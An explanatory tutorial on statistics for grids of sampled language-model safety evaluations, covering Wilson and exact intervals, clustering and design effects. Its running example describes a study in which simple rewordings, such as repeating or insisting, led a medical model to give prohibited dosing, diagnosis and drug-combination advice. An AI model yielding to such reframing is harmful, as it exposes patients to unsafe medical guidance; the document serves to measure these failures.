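# Confidence intervals and multiple-comparison control for grids of sampled safety evaluations: Wilson intervals, McNemar tests and Benjamini-Hochberg

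## What is a grid of sampled safety evaluations, and where does chance enter it?

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model does something it should not do, such as telling a patient exactly how much of a drug to take. Evaluators send the model a list of prompts, collect the responses and label each one as acceptable or not. They usually also want to know whether a newer model fails less often than an older one, or whether failures become more common when users phrase the same request differently, so they run the same prompts again under each variation. This produces a grid of failure rates, and some of the differences between those rates are due to chance.

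Three statistical tools help readers interpret such a grid. Edwin Wilson published an interval for proportions in 1927, Quinn McNemar published a test for paired proportions in 1947, and Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for handling many tests at once in 1995.

### A small invented grid

A *grid* is a set of evaluations that tests each model on each prompt under each condition. A *condition* is a setting, system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) or rewording that the evaluator varies between runs on the same prompts. A *sample* is one response from a model to one prompt. A *judge* labels each response, and may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. A *failure* is a response that the judge labels as breaking the safety criterion, and every other response is a pass.

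The table below shows two models under two conditions on five prompts, with one sample each.

| Prompt | Model A, baseline | Model A, reworded | Model B, baseline | Model B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | failure | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | failure | pass | failure |
| 3 | failure | failure | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | failure | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Failure rate | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

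A *cell* is one combination of model, condition and prompt category. All five prompts here belong to one category, so each column is a cell. A cell with N prompts and K samples per prompt has n = N × K responses. If x of them are failures, the observed failure rate is p̂ = x/n. The true failure rate p is the rate the evaluator would find with unlimited data.

The bottom row gives Model B a rate of 20% under both conditions, but it doesn't show that prompt 2 changed from pass to failure and prompt 4 from failure to pass. A change in either direction is a *failure transition*. Let b be the number of prompts that pass under the baseline and fail under the other condition, and let c be the number that do the reverse. Model A has b = 2 and c = 0, and Model B has b = 1 and c = 1.

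### The running example: a medical model

A real grid has the same structure but is larger. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, tested a small medical model whose weights Google lets anyone download. The model card, the developer's public description of the model, lists things the model must not do. Buskila took five of them: naming a specific dose, giving a definitive diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, ruling on whether two drugs are safe together, and advising someone that emergency care can wait.

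Each behaviour has 50 questions, and a safe model would decline to give what any of them asks for. Every question appears in six wordings. One is the unchanged question, which serves as the baseline. The other five are changes that a person with no technical skill could make: one repeats the question, two insist on an answer, and two put the question in a context that makes it look legitimate. Buskila drew three samples for each question in each wording, with the sampling settings left at their defaults. That makes 5 × 50 × 6 × 3 = 4,500 responses in 30 cells, with N = 50, K = 3 and n = 150 in each cell. (One response never received a valid label, so one cell has 149.)

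Three judges then labeled every response as a refusal, a hedge or compliance. Compliance counts as a failure. The primary judge is a language model with a written rubric. The second is a set of text-matching rules. The third is a model that estimates whether the response implies a given statement, in this case that the assistant provided the prohibited content.

A program wrote the questions by filling slots in templates with items from short lists. All 50 questions about drug combinations draw on just 15 pairs of drugs, so each pair appears more than three times on average. This repetition matters for the statistics because the 50 questions provide less information than 50 unrelated ones would.

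### Where chance enters

If Buskila had built the whole grid a second time, starting with new questions, the 30 failure rates would have come out somewhat different, even with the same model and wordings.

Part of the difference would come from the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Some draws are harder than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the random choice of questions moves scores like these by about 5 questions (one standard deviation), so a gap of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better.

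Whether this source of chance matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for the broader accuracy are wider because they have to allow for the choice of questions. Safety evaluators nearly always care about the broader accuracy, since a deployed medical model will face questions beyond those 250. But the population is hypothetical here, because a template program generated the questions instead of sampling them at random from a larger set. It is therefore up to the evaluator to say which questions the results are supposed to represent.

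The response itself also depends partly on chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the five runs. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable word, the figure was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to the judge. The labels were refuse, partial and comply, and using three labels makes changes more common than using two. Across all 20 runs per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label when there were three labels. With two,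 the figure was 11.4% or 17.8%, depending on how partial answers were classified.

A little notation keeps prompts and responses apart. Let θᵢ be the probability that a response to prompt i is a failure, as Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, define it for any yes-or-no behaviour. The true rate p is the average of θ over the population of prompts. For a single response to a randomly chosen prompt, the variance splits exactly in two:

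$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \operatorname{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The first term on the right comes from the choice of prompt, the second from the randomness of the response. Suppose two models both fail 20% of the time. One always fails on a fifth of all prompts and never on the rest, while the other has a 20% chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but all of it comes from the prompts for the first model and from the responses for the second. With one sample per prompt, the two look identical. If an evaluator runs the same prompts again, the first model gets exactly the same score, which the evaluator could easily mistake for precision. Wang criticises evaluations that measure noise only by repeating runs, because repeating fixed questions cannot reveal the variance that comes from choosing them.

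The judge is another source of chance, because a judge that is itself a language model can give different labels to the same text. Larsen found 154 prompts on which one model had produced five identical responses at temperature 0, and the judge's labels disagreed on 9 of them. Kher and colleagues point out that when the judge is random, θ describes the whole pipeline, not the model alone. A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient, and that error will not show up as variation.

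In some evaluations, the choice of judge is the largest source of variation in the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular responses made up another 16.7%. The usual standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) were 53–70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, both in this application and in a second one on political ideology. Adding prompts does not remove the judge's error, because the same judge labels the new responses too. The error can also vary across the grid, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse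 on the outputs of other models. The Wilson interval, McNemar's test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure all take the labels as given, so they do not account for uncertainty from the judge.

### Tests, p-values and power

In one cell of the grid, model A failed on three of the five reworded prompts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether this result is compatible with a true failure rate of 20%. The assumption that the true failure rate, p, is 0.2 is the *null hypothesis*. In most tests, the null hypothesis states that nothing has changed or that two things do not differ.

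If the five prompts are independent draws and p really is 0.2, the chance of exactly three failures is 5.12%, of four 0.64%, and of five 0.03%. Three or more failures therefore turn up about 5.8% of the time. This is the *p-value*, 0.058: the probability, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It counts only surprisingly high results. A two-sided test counts surprisingly low ones as well.)

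Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, a cut-off they should fix before they see the data. A *false positive* is a rejection of a null hypothesis that is true, and the cut-off limits how often this happens over many uses of the test. With five prompts, only four or five failures would bring the p-value below 0.05, so the test produces a false positive just 0.7% of the time. This strictness lowers the test's *power*, which is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. If Model A's real rate under the rewording is 60%, the chance of four or more failures is about 34%, so a test with five prompts would miss this tripling of the failure rate about two times in three.

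Adding prompts increases statistical power, but detecting a small difference takes many prompts. In one of Miller's worked examples, two models answer the same questions and their scores are moderately correlated. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate then requires about 969 independent questions.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 ways people misread these quantities. The most common is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although the p-value is calculated by assuming that it is. A large p-value also doesn't show that nothing changed, since the same data usually fit many other hypotheses. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed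 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors among researchers and statistics teachers as well as students.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

A test checks one candidate value for the true rate. If an evaluator runs the test for every value from 0% to 100%, the values it does not reject form a *confidence interval*. With a 5% cut-off, split evenly between results that are too high and too low, three failures in five prompts give a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. The interval covers most of the scale because five prompts provide little information about the true rate.

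The 95% describes the method. If many evaluators each run a valid experiment and compute an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals will contain the true rate. The share that does is the method's *coverage*. A single interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the data alone do not give the probability that it does. Coverage depends on the assumptions behind the interval. If an evaluator treats 150 responses to 50 questions as independent, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time.

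Readers who conclude that two cells in a grid have the same rate because their intervals overlap can be wrong, so comparing cells requires a method that assesses the difference directly. Greenland and colleagues give an example with two averages whose 95% intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

### Three questions and their tools

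The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate in one cell, made up of all the rates that a particular test of a proportion would not reject. In the medical grid, it is calculated from x failures among 150 responses.

Both conditions use the same prompts, so an unlucky draw of hard prompts raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. McNemar's test uses this pairing to test whether the condition changed the rate. It counts only the prompts whose outcome differs between the conditions, b in one direction and c in the other, and checks whether b and c are further apart than chance would readily make them.

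Comparing each of Buskila's five altered wordings with the baseline, separately for each prohibited behaviour, takes 25 tests. If no wording had any effect, a 5% false-positive rate per test would still produce 1.25 "significant" changes on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections by setting a stricter significance threshold that depends on the whole list of p-values.

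## How uncertain is the failure rate in one cell?

Take a cell with 50 prompts, one response to each, and 7 failures. The observed failure rate is 14%. If the prompts are independent draws, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a biased coin. Introductory textbooks give this interval for the true rate p:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

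The square root is the estimated standard error, here 4.9 percentage points. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The interval for 7 failures in 50 therefore runs from 4.4% to 23.6%.

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list Miller's paper on error bars and the report on Meta's Llama 3 models among the works that recommend or use CLT-based intervals. The Wald interval works well for a model that gets 60% of several thousand questions right, but badly for the small cells and near-zero failure rates that safety evaluations tend to have.

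### Why the textbook interval breaks down near 0 and 1

With no failures, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 responses without a failure don't prove that the model never fails. With one failure in 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although no rate can be negative. The lower limit is negative whenever p̂ is above zero but less than z²/(n + z²), which includes every cell with one, two or three failures once n is at least 14. The same problems occur near 100%, where the upper limit can exceed 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where the textbook intervals for some models had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0% to 100%.

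The interval would still be unreliable if an evaluator cut off the negative part and treated cells with no failures as a special case, because the standard error is calculated from p̂ itself. When a cell happens to have too few failures, p̂ is too low and the interval is also too narrow, so it often misses the true rate. If a model's true failure rate is 2% and an evaluator tests it on 50 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the interval then has zero width at 0%. Its coverage is therefore only about 64%, against a nominal 95%.

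The textbook interval's coverage does not improve steadily with more data. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage for many combinations of p and n. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591 and then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. It falls because the upper limit for a sample with one failure is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. About 15% of evaluations of this size have exactly one failure, and at n = 592 their intervals all start to miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and drops to 85.2% at n = 954.

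These jumps happen because the number of failures must be a whole number, and they also occur at mid-range failure rates. When the true rate is 50%, the textbook interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 responses and 90.4% with 18.

Many textbooks add a condition, such as requiring the expected numbers of failures and passes to both be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from 11 popular texts and found none adequate. In large samples, coverage can still be as low as 87.0% when both expected counts are at least 5, and 90.5% when both are at least 10. An evaluator also can't check whether the expected counts are large enough, because they depend on the unknown true rate.

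### Deriving the Wilson interval

The remedy goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. The idea is to test every candidate value of p and to use, for each one, the standard error that would hold if that candidate were true. If the true rate is p, then p̂ has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), with no hat on the p. The test that compares p̂ with p in these units is a *score test*, and it does not reject p as long as

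$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The textbook interval comes from the same inequality with p̂ in place of p under the root. That makes it easy to solve, but it is also the source of the trouble described above. Solving the correct version takes a little more algebra. Both sides are non-negative, so squaring them does not change which values of p satisfy the inequality:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

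Multiplying by n, expanding the brackets and collecting the powers of p gives

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0$$

The left side is a quadratic in p with a positive leading coefficient, so its graph is a parabola that opens upwards and is at or below zero only between its two roots. The roots are the limits of the interval. The quadratic formula gives them, and writing x for the number of failures, np̂, makes the result tidier:

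$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 95% confidence, z² = 3.84. With 7 failures in 50, the centre is (7 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 16.6%. The value under the root is 7 × 43/50 + 0.96 = 6.98, and its square root is 2.64. Multiplying that by 1.96/53.84 gives a half-width of 9.6 points, so the Wilson interval is 7.0% to 26.2%.

In this example the two intervals have almost exactly the same width, but the Wilson interval sits 2.6 points higher. This shift is an improvement because the Wilson interval excludes a true rate of 5% and includes one of 24%, while the textbook interval does the reverse. At a true rate of 5%, a cell of 50 would have 7 or more failures only 1.2% of the time, whereas at 24% it would have 7 or fewer 6.2% of the time.

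### Why the centre moves towards one half

The centre of the Wilson interval is not p̂. It can be rewritten as a weighted average of p̂ and one half:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} = \frac{n}{n+z^2}\,\hat p + \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}\cdot\frac12$$

The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is the failure rate the cell would have with 3.84 extra responses, half of them failures. It is a weighted average of the observed rate p̂ and one half, and the weight on one half falls from 43% with 5 responses to 7.1% with 50 and 2.5% with 150. In a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull point out that the variance in the formula for the interval's width is also a weighted average, with the same weights, of the variance at p̂ and the variance at one half.

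The interval is pulled towards 50% because the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. When p̂ is 14%, candidate rates above it have larger standard errors than those below it, so they can lie further from p̂ before the test rejects them. The interval therefore reaches 12.2 points above the observed rate and only 7.0 points below it. The calculation uses no prior belief that failure rates are near 50%. The best single estimate for the cell is still 14%, and a chart should mark that value, with error bars of unequal length around it.

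The limits can never fall outside 0% and 100%, because the standard error of a candidate is zero at both ends of the scale.

### Cells with no failures

When x = 0, the score inequality becomes p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper limit:

$$p \le \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

The lower limit is zero. With no failures in 100 responses, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

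A clean cell is also simple enough for an exact calculation. The chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each side, so the exact upper limit is the rate at which a clean cell would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For n = 100 this is 3.6%, slightly below the Wilson limit. It is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the same exact binomial calculation to any number of failures.

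Many evaluators want only an upper limit on the failure rate of a clean cell. They can put the whole 5% on one side and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 2.95% for n = 100. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit after n clean responses is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Its limit is always slightly higher than the exact one, so the error is on the cautious side.

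The Wilson upper limit is too low for this one-sided use. For a one-sided 95% limit, z is 1.645 and z² is 2.71, so the formula gives 2.71/102.71 = 2.6%, which is below the exact limit. If the true rate is 2.7%, a cell of 100 responses has no failures 6.5% of the time, and each time the Wilson limit of 2.6% is below the true rate. A valid 95% limit would be too low at most 5% of the time.

| Clean responses | Wilson, two-sided | Exact, two-sided | Wilson, one-sided | Exact, one-sided | Rule of three |
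|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.13% | 7.11% | 5.13% | 5.82% | 6.00% |
| 100 | 3.70% | 3.62% | 2.63% | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 300 | 1.26% | 1.22% | 0.89% | 0.99% | 1.00% |

The good agreement in the two-sided columns is partly coincidence. When a cell has no failures and n is large, the Wilson limit is about z²/n and the exact limit is about −ln(tail)/n, where the tail is 0.025 for a two-sided interval and 0.05 for a one-sided limit. The numerators are 3.84 and 3.69 two-sided, but 2.71 and 3.00 one-sided. The score test behind the Wilson interval relies on a symmetric normal curve, but the distribution of the number of failures is skewed to the right when only a few are expected. Brown and colleagues note that skewness is a secondary source of error for two-sided intervals but can be the larger one for one-sided limits. An evaluator who reports "at most" a certain failure rate should therefore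 use the exact limit or the rule of three. The evaluator also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided limit before seeing the data, because switching after seeing no failures lowers the limit from 3.6% to 2.95% without any new evidence.

### How often the Wilson interval contains the true rate

The coverage of the Wilson interval also jumps as p and n change, because failures still come in whole numbers, but stays much closer to 95%. Brown and colleagues found that, in large samples, it never falls below 92% when the expected numbers of failures and passes are both at least 1. When both are at least 5, the minimum is 93.6%, compared with 87.0% for the textbook interval. For the model that fails 2% of the time, tested on 50 prompts, coverage is 92% with the Wilson interval and 64% with the textbook interval.

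The exception is at true rates very close to zero. Coverage drops to about 84% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. This happens because the lower Wilson limit for a single failure in a large cell is 0.1765/n. If the true rate is slightly below that, every cell with at least one failure produces an interval entirely above the true rate. Only cells with no failures give intervals that contain it, and the probability of no failures is e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%. At a true rate slightly above 0.1765/n, the interval for a single failure also contains the true rate, and coverage jumps to about 99%.

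In a cell with 150 responses, the dip in coverage occurs at a true failure rate of about 0.12%, or one failure in 850 responses. Models with good safeguards may well fail this rarely. When the interval misses the true rate here, it is because an unlucky failure has made the model look worse than it is. These misses would not lead an evaluator to declare an unsafe model safe, but they could produce false alarms in a large grid of cells with very low failure rates.

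Brown and colleagues correct the lower limit when a cell has only one, two or three failures. For one failure in n samples, the corrected limit is 0.051/n, the failure rate at which the chance of seeing at least one failure is 5%. For one failure in 50, this reduces the lower limit from 0.35% to 0.10%. The upper limit, which usually matters more for safety, stays the same.

### Clopper-Pearson, Agresti-Coull and Jeffreys

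Three other intervals compete with Wilson's. The table shows what each gives for the two worked examples.

| Interval | 7 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 4.4% to 23.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 26.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.8% to 26.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Agresti-Coull | 6.6% to 26.5% | −0.7% to 4.4% |
| Jeffreys | 6.5% to 25.5% | 0% to 2.5% |

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. (The interval of 15% to 95% given earlier for three failures in five prompts is a Clopper-Pearson interval. Wilson's would be 23% to 88%.) Its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate and every sample size, which is not true of any other interval in the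 table. However, the interval is wide, and its coverage is often well above 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the guarantee is strictly required. Some safety decisions do require it. For example, if a developer has promised to release a model only when the upper limit is below a fixed threshold, a slightly wider interval is better than one whose coverage occasionally falls to 92%.

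The *Agresti-Coull* interval takes the centre of the Wilson interval, p̃ = (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), and puts it into the textbook formula, with n + z² in place of n. At 95% confidence, this is nearly the same as adding two failures and two passes to the data and using the textbook formula. The interval is never narrower than Wilson's. When the failure rate is near zero, it is conservative, and its lower limit can be negative, in which case evaluators should report zero. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) showed that on average it is always the longest of the alternatives the paper compared with the textbook interval. Its advantage is that people can remember it and work it out by hand.

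The *Jeffreys* interval is a Bayesian interval, computed by updating a prior distribution over the possible rates with the data. The prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After x failures in n responses, the updated distribution is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is its middle 95%. The limits have no simple formula, but statistical software can compute them. Despite its Bayesian origin, the interval has good coverage. Brown and colleagues explain this by showing that it is close to a version of Clopper-Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail, which removes most of the excess width.

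The one weakness of the Jeffreys interval that matters for safety work is that its upper limit is too low in a clean cell. For 0 failures in 100 the limit is 2.5%, but a model with a true rate just above that would produce a clean cell about 8% of the time. Brown and colleagues correct this by substituting the exact limit, 3.6%. A software package may not make this correction, so it is worth checking before using its Jeffreys intervals on clean cells.

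For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull similar and recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest. Agresti and Coull call these recommendations reasonable, but they prefer to use Wilson in practice and teach their own interval in elementary courses. Wilson is the better choice for safety evaluations. Simplicity matters little when software does the calculation (SciPy, a standard Python library, has both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson built in), and Agresti-Coull differs most from Wilson near zero, where most safety results lie. For 0 failures in 100, the Agresti-Coull upper limit is 4.4%, compared with 3.6% from the exact calculation.

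### Simulations of small evaluations

Brown and colleagues wrote for statisticians in general. Two more recent studies examine whether their conclusions hold for language model evaluations, many of which have fewer than 100 items.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals for every dataset by several methods and measured each method's coverage. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random numbers, and the results barely changed.

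The textbook interval contained the true rate less often than it should at small sample sizes, and even at 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The 92.5% figure understates the problem for safety evaluations. When true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one in ten is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so the average mostly reflects rates at which the textbook interval works fairly well. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with rates clustered in other parts of the range, and with success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95% (the last equivalent to a 5% failure rate). The methods ranked much the same, though the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples when the true rates did not match their starting assumption.

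The full title of their paper warns against using the textbook method with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". The paper rightly gives no exact cut-off, because no single number of responses would be safe. When the failure rate is near zero, coverage depends mainly on the expected number of failures. A few hundred responses are plenty when a model fails 30% of the time, but at a failure rate of 0.5% the textbook interval has only 79% coverage even with 592 responses.

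Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods under harsher conditions to choose the defaults for evalstats, a free Python package that analyses AI evaluations. The simulations for a single proportion used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%. Each combination of settings had 2,000 simulated datasets of up to 100 items. In a second set of tests, Arawjo drew small random subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value.

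One of the methods was the bootstrap, which researchers often recommend when they distrust formulas. An evaluator draws many datasets of the same size from the observed labels, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their failure rates as the interval. The table gives Arawjo's results, with width in percentage points. "Lowest coverage" is the worst coverage across all combinations of true rate and sample size.

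| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width | Coverage on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |

The bootstrap performs almost exactly like the textbook interval, and for much the same reason. If a cell has no failures, every dataset resampled from it has no failures either, so the bootstrap interval also runs from 0% to 0%. This explains how coverage can fall as low as 16.6%. A model with a 2% failure rate, for instance, produces no failures on ten prompts 82% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Average bootstrap coverage was 69% with 15 items and 91% with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items,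 and Bowyer and colleagues, who resampled each dataset 10,000 times, also found that their coverage was too low. The textbook and bootstrap intervals are the narrowest in the table because they leave out rates that they should include.

Arawjo chose Wilson as the default for pass-or-fail data because it was consistent with the package's other, mostly non-Bayesian methods. Jeffreys did marginally better on a score that combines interval width with a penalty for misses, but the difference between the two methods is too small to matter outside clean cells. Clopper-Pearson kept its coverage guarantee, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

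The lowest Wilson coverage in these simulations was 90.8%, well above the 84% that Brown and colleagues found, because the simulations never had few enough expected failures to reach that dip. The dip occurs at 0.1765 expected failures, and the simulations' minimum failure rate of 2% gives 0.2, just above that, even with ten items. Evaluators who study much rarer failures should therefore rely on the exact calculation of the dip, not on the 90.8%.

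All these coverage figures assume that the labels in the cell are independent, but labels from repeated samples of the same prompt usually are not.

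## What changes when each prompt is sampled several times?

The baseline in Buskila's medical grid has 250 questions with three responses to each. Of the 749 labelled responses, 217 are failures, a rate of 29.0%. The published Wilson interval, 25.8% to 32.3%, would be right for about 750 unrelated questions asked once each. But a second response to the same question adds less information than a response to a new one, because a model that says whether two drugs are safe together will probably do so again when asked the same question.

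### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The responses to one prompt form a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. For pass-or-fail labels, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

Here θ is again a prompt's failure probability. Two models described earlier both fail 20% of the time. The one that always fails on a fifth of prompts has ρ = 1, and the one with the same chance of failing on every prompt has ρ = 0. NIST gives a real example from a reasoning benchmark, where a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. ρ is higher on the table problems because the models were more consistent when repeating a question and their results varied more between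 questions.

To see what ρ does to the uncertainty, suppose that each of N prompts has m responses. Each response has variance p(1 − p), and any two responses to the same prompt have covariance ρp(1 − p). The m responses form m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of failures on one prompt has variance p(1 − p)[m + m(m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that prompt's failure rate, and dividing by N gives the variance of the average over N independent prompts:

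$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without the bracket, this is the variance for Nm independent responses. The bracket is the *design effect*, a quantity survey statisticians have used for decades. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. The table shows the result for the medical baseline, where m = 3.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
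|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 750 | 25.8% to 32.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 375 | 24.6% to 33.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 250 | 23.7% to 34.9% |

With three samples per prompt, an evaluator can estimate ρ by counting split prompts, meaning those with at least one pass and one failure among their three responses. A prompt splits with probability 3θ(1 − θ). If s is the share of prompts that split, the average of θ(1 − θ) is therefore about s/3, and

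$$\hat\rho \approx 1-\frac{s}{3\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

Buskila doesn't report s, but does report 89.8% agreement with the majority label across the whole grid. If this is the average share of a question's three responses that carry the most common label, about 31% of questions split and ρ is about 0.57. If it is the share of questions on which all three responses agreed, ρ is about 0.86. Both values of ρ are slightly low, because a split between a refusal and a hedge counts as disagreement here although neither is a failure. If the baseline resembles the rest of the grid, its 750 responses carry about as much information as 275 to 350 independent ones.

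Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, put the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three conditions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171. But each prompt had about 25 responses, so the design effect was 5.15, and 8,830 responses carried as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, the square root of 5.15. Its main effects kept their direction when the prompt was the unit of analysis.

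### Templates and categories

Clustering can also come from how the questions were written. Buskila's program built the 50 questions about each behaviour from five sentence templates, and the model may treat questions from the same template alike. If the program used the templates equally, each produced ten questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of just 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. The 50 questions would then give about as much information as 26 independent ones, even if each were sampled only once.

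The effect of shared sources varies widely between benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 within templates on a set of school mathematics problems that contains many variants of each template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.24 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. On a software benchmark with tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was under 0.04 for a typical system. An evaluator therefore can't use a value of ρ from another field for medical templates.

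The five prohibited behaviours also group the questions, but accounting for them narrows the interval. Baseline failure rates range from 2% for putting off emergency care to 87% for drug combinations, and these differences account for almost half of the total variance. A repeat of the experiment with new questions would still have 50 on each behaviour, so this part of the variance would not change the overall rate. If every question always gets the same label, which is the worst case for repeated sampling, the interval is about 24.9% to 33.1% with the mix of behaviours held fixed, compared with 23.7% to 34.9% when the calculation ignores the behaviours.

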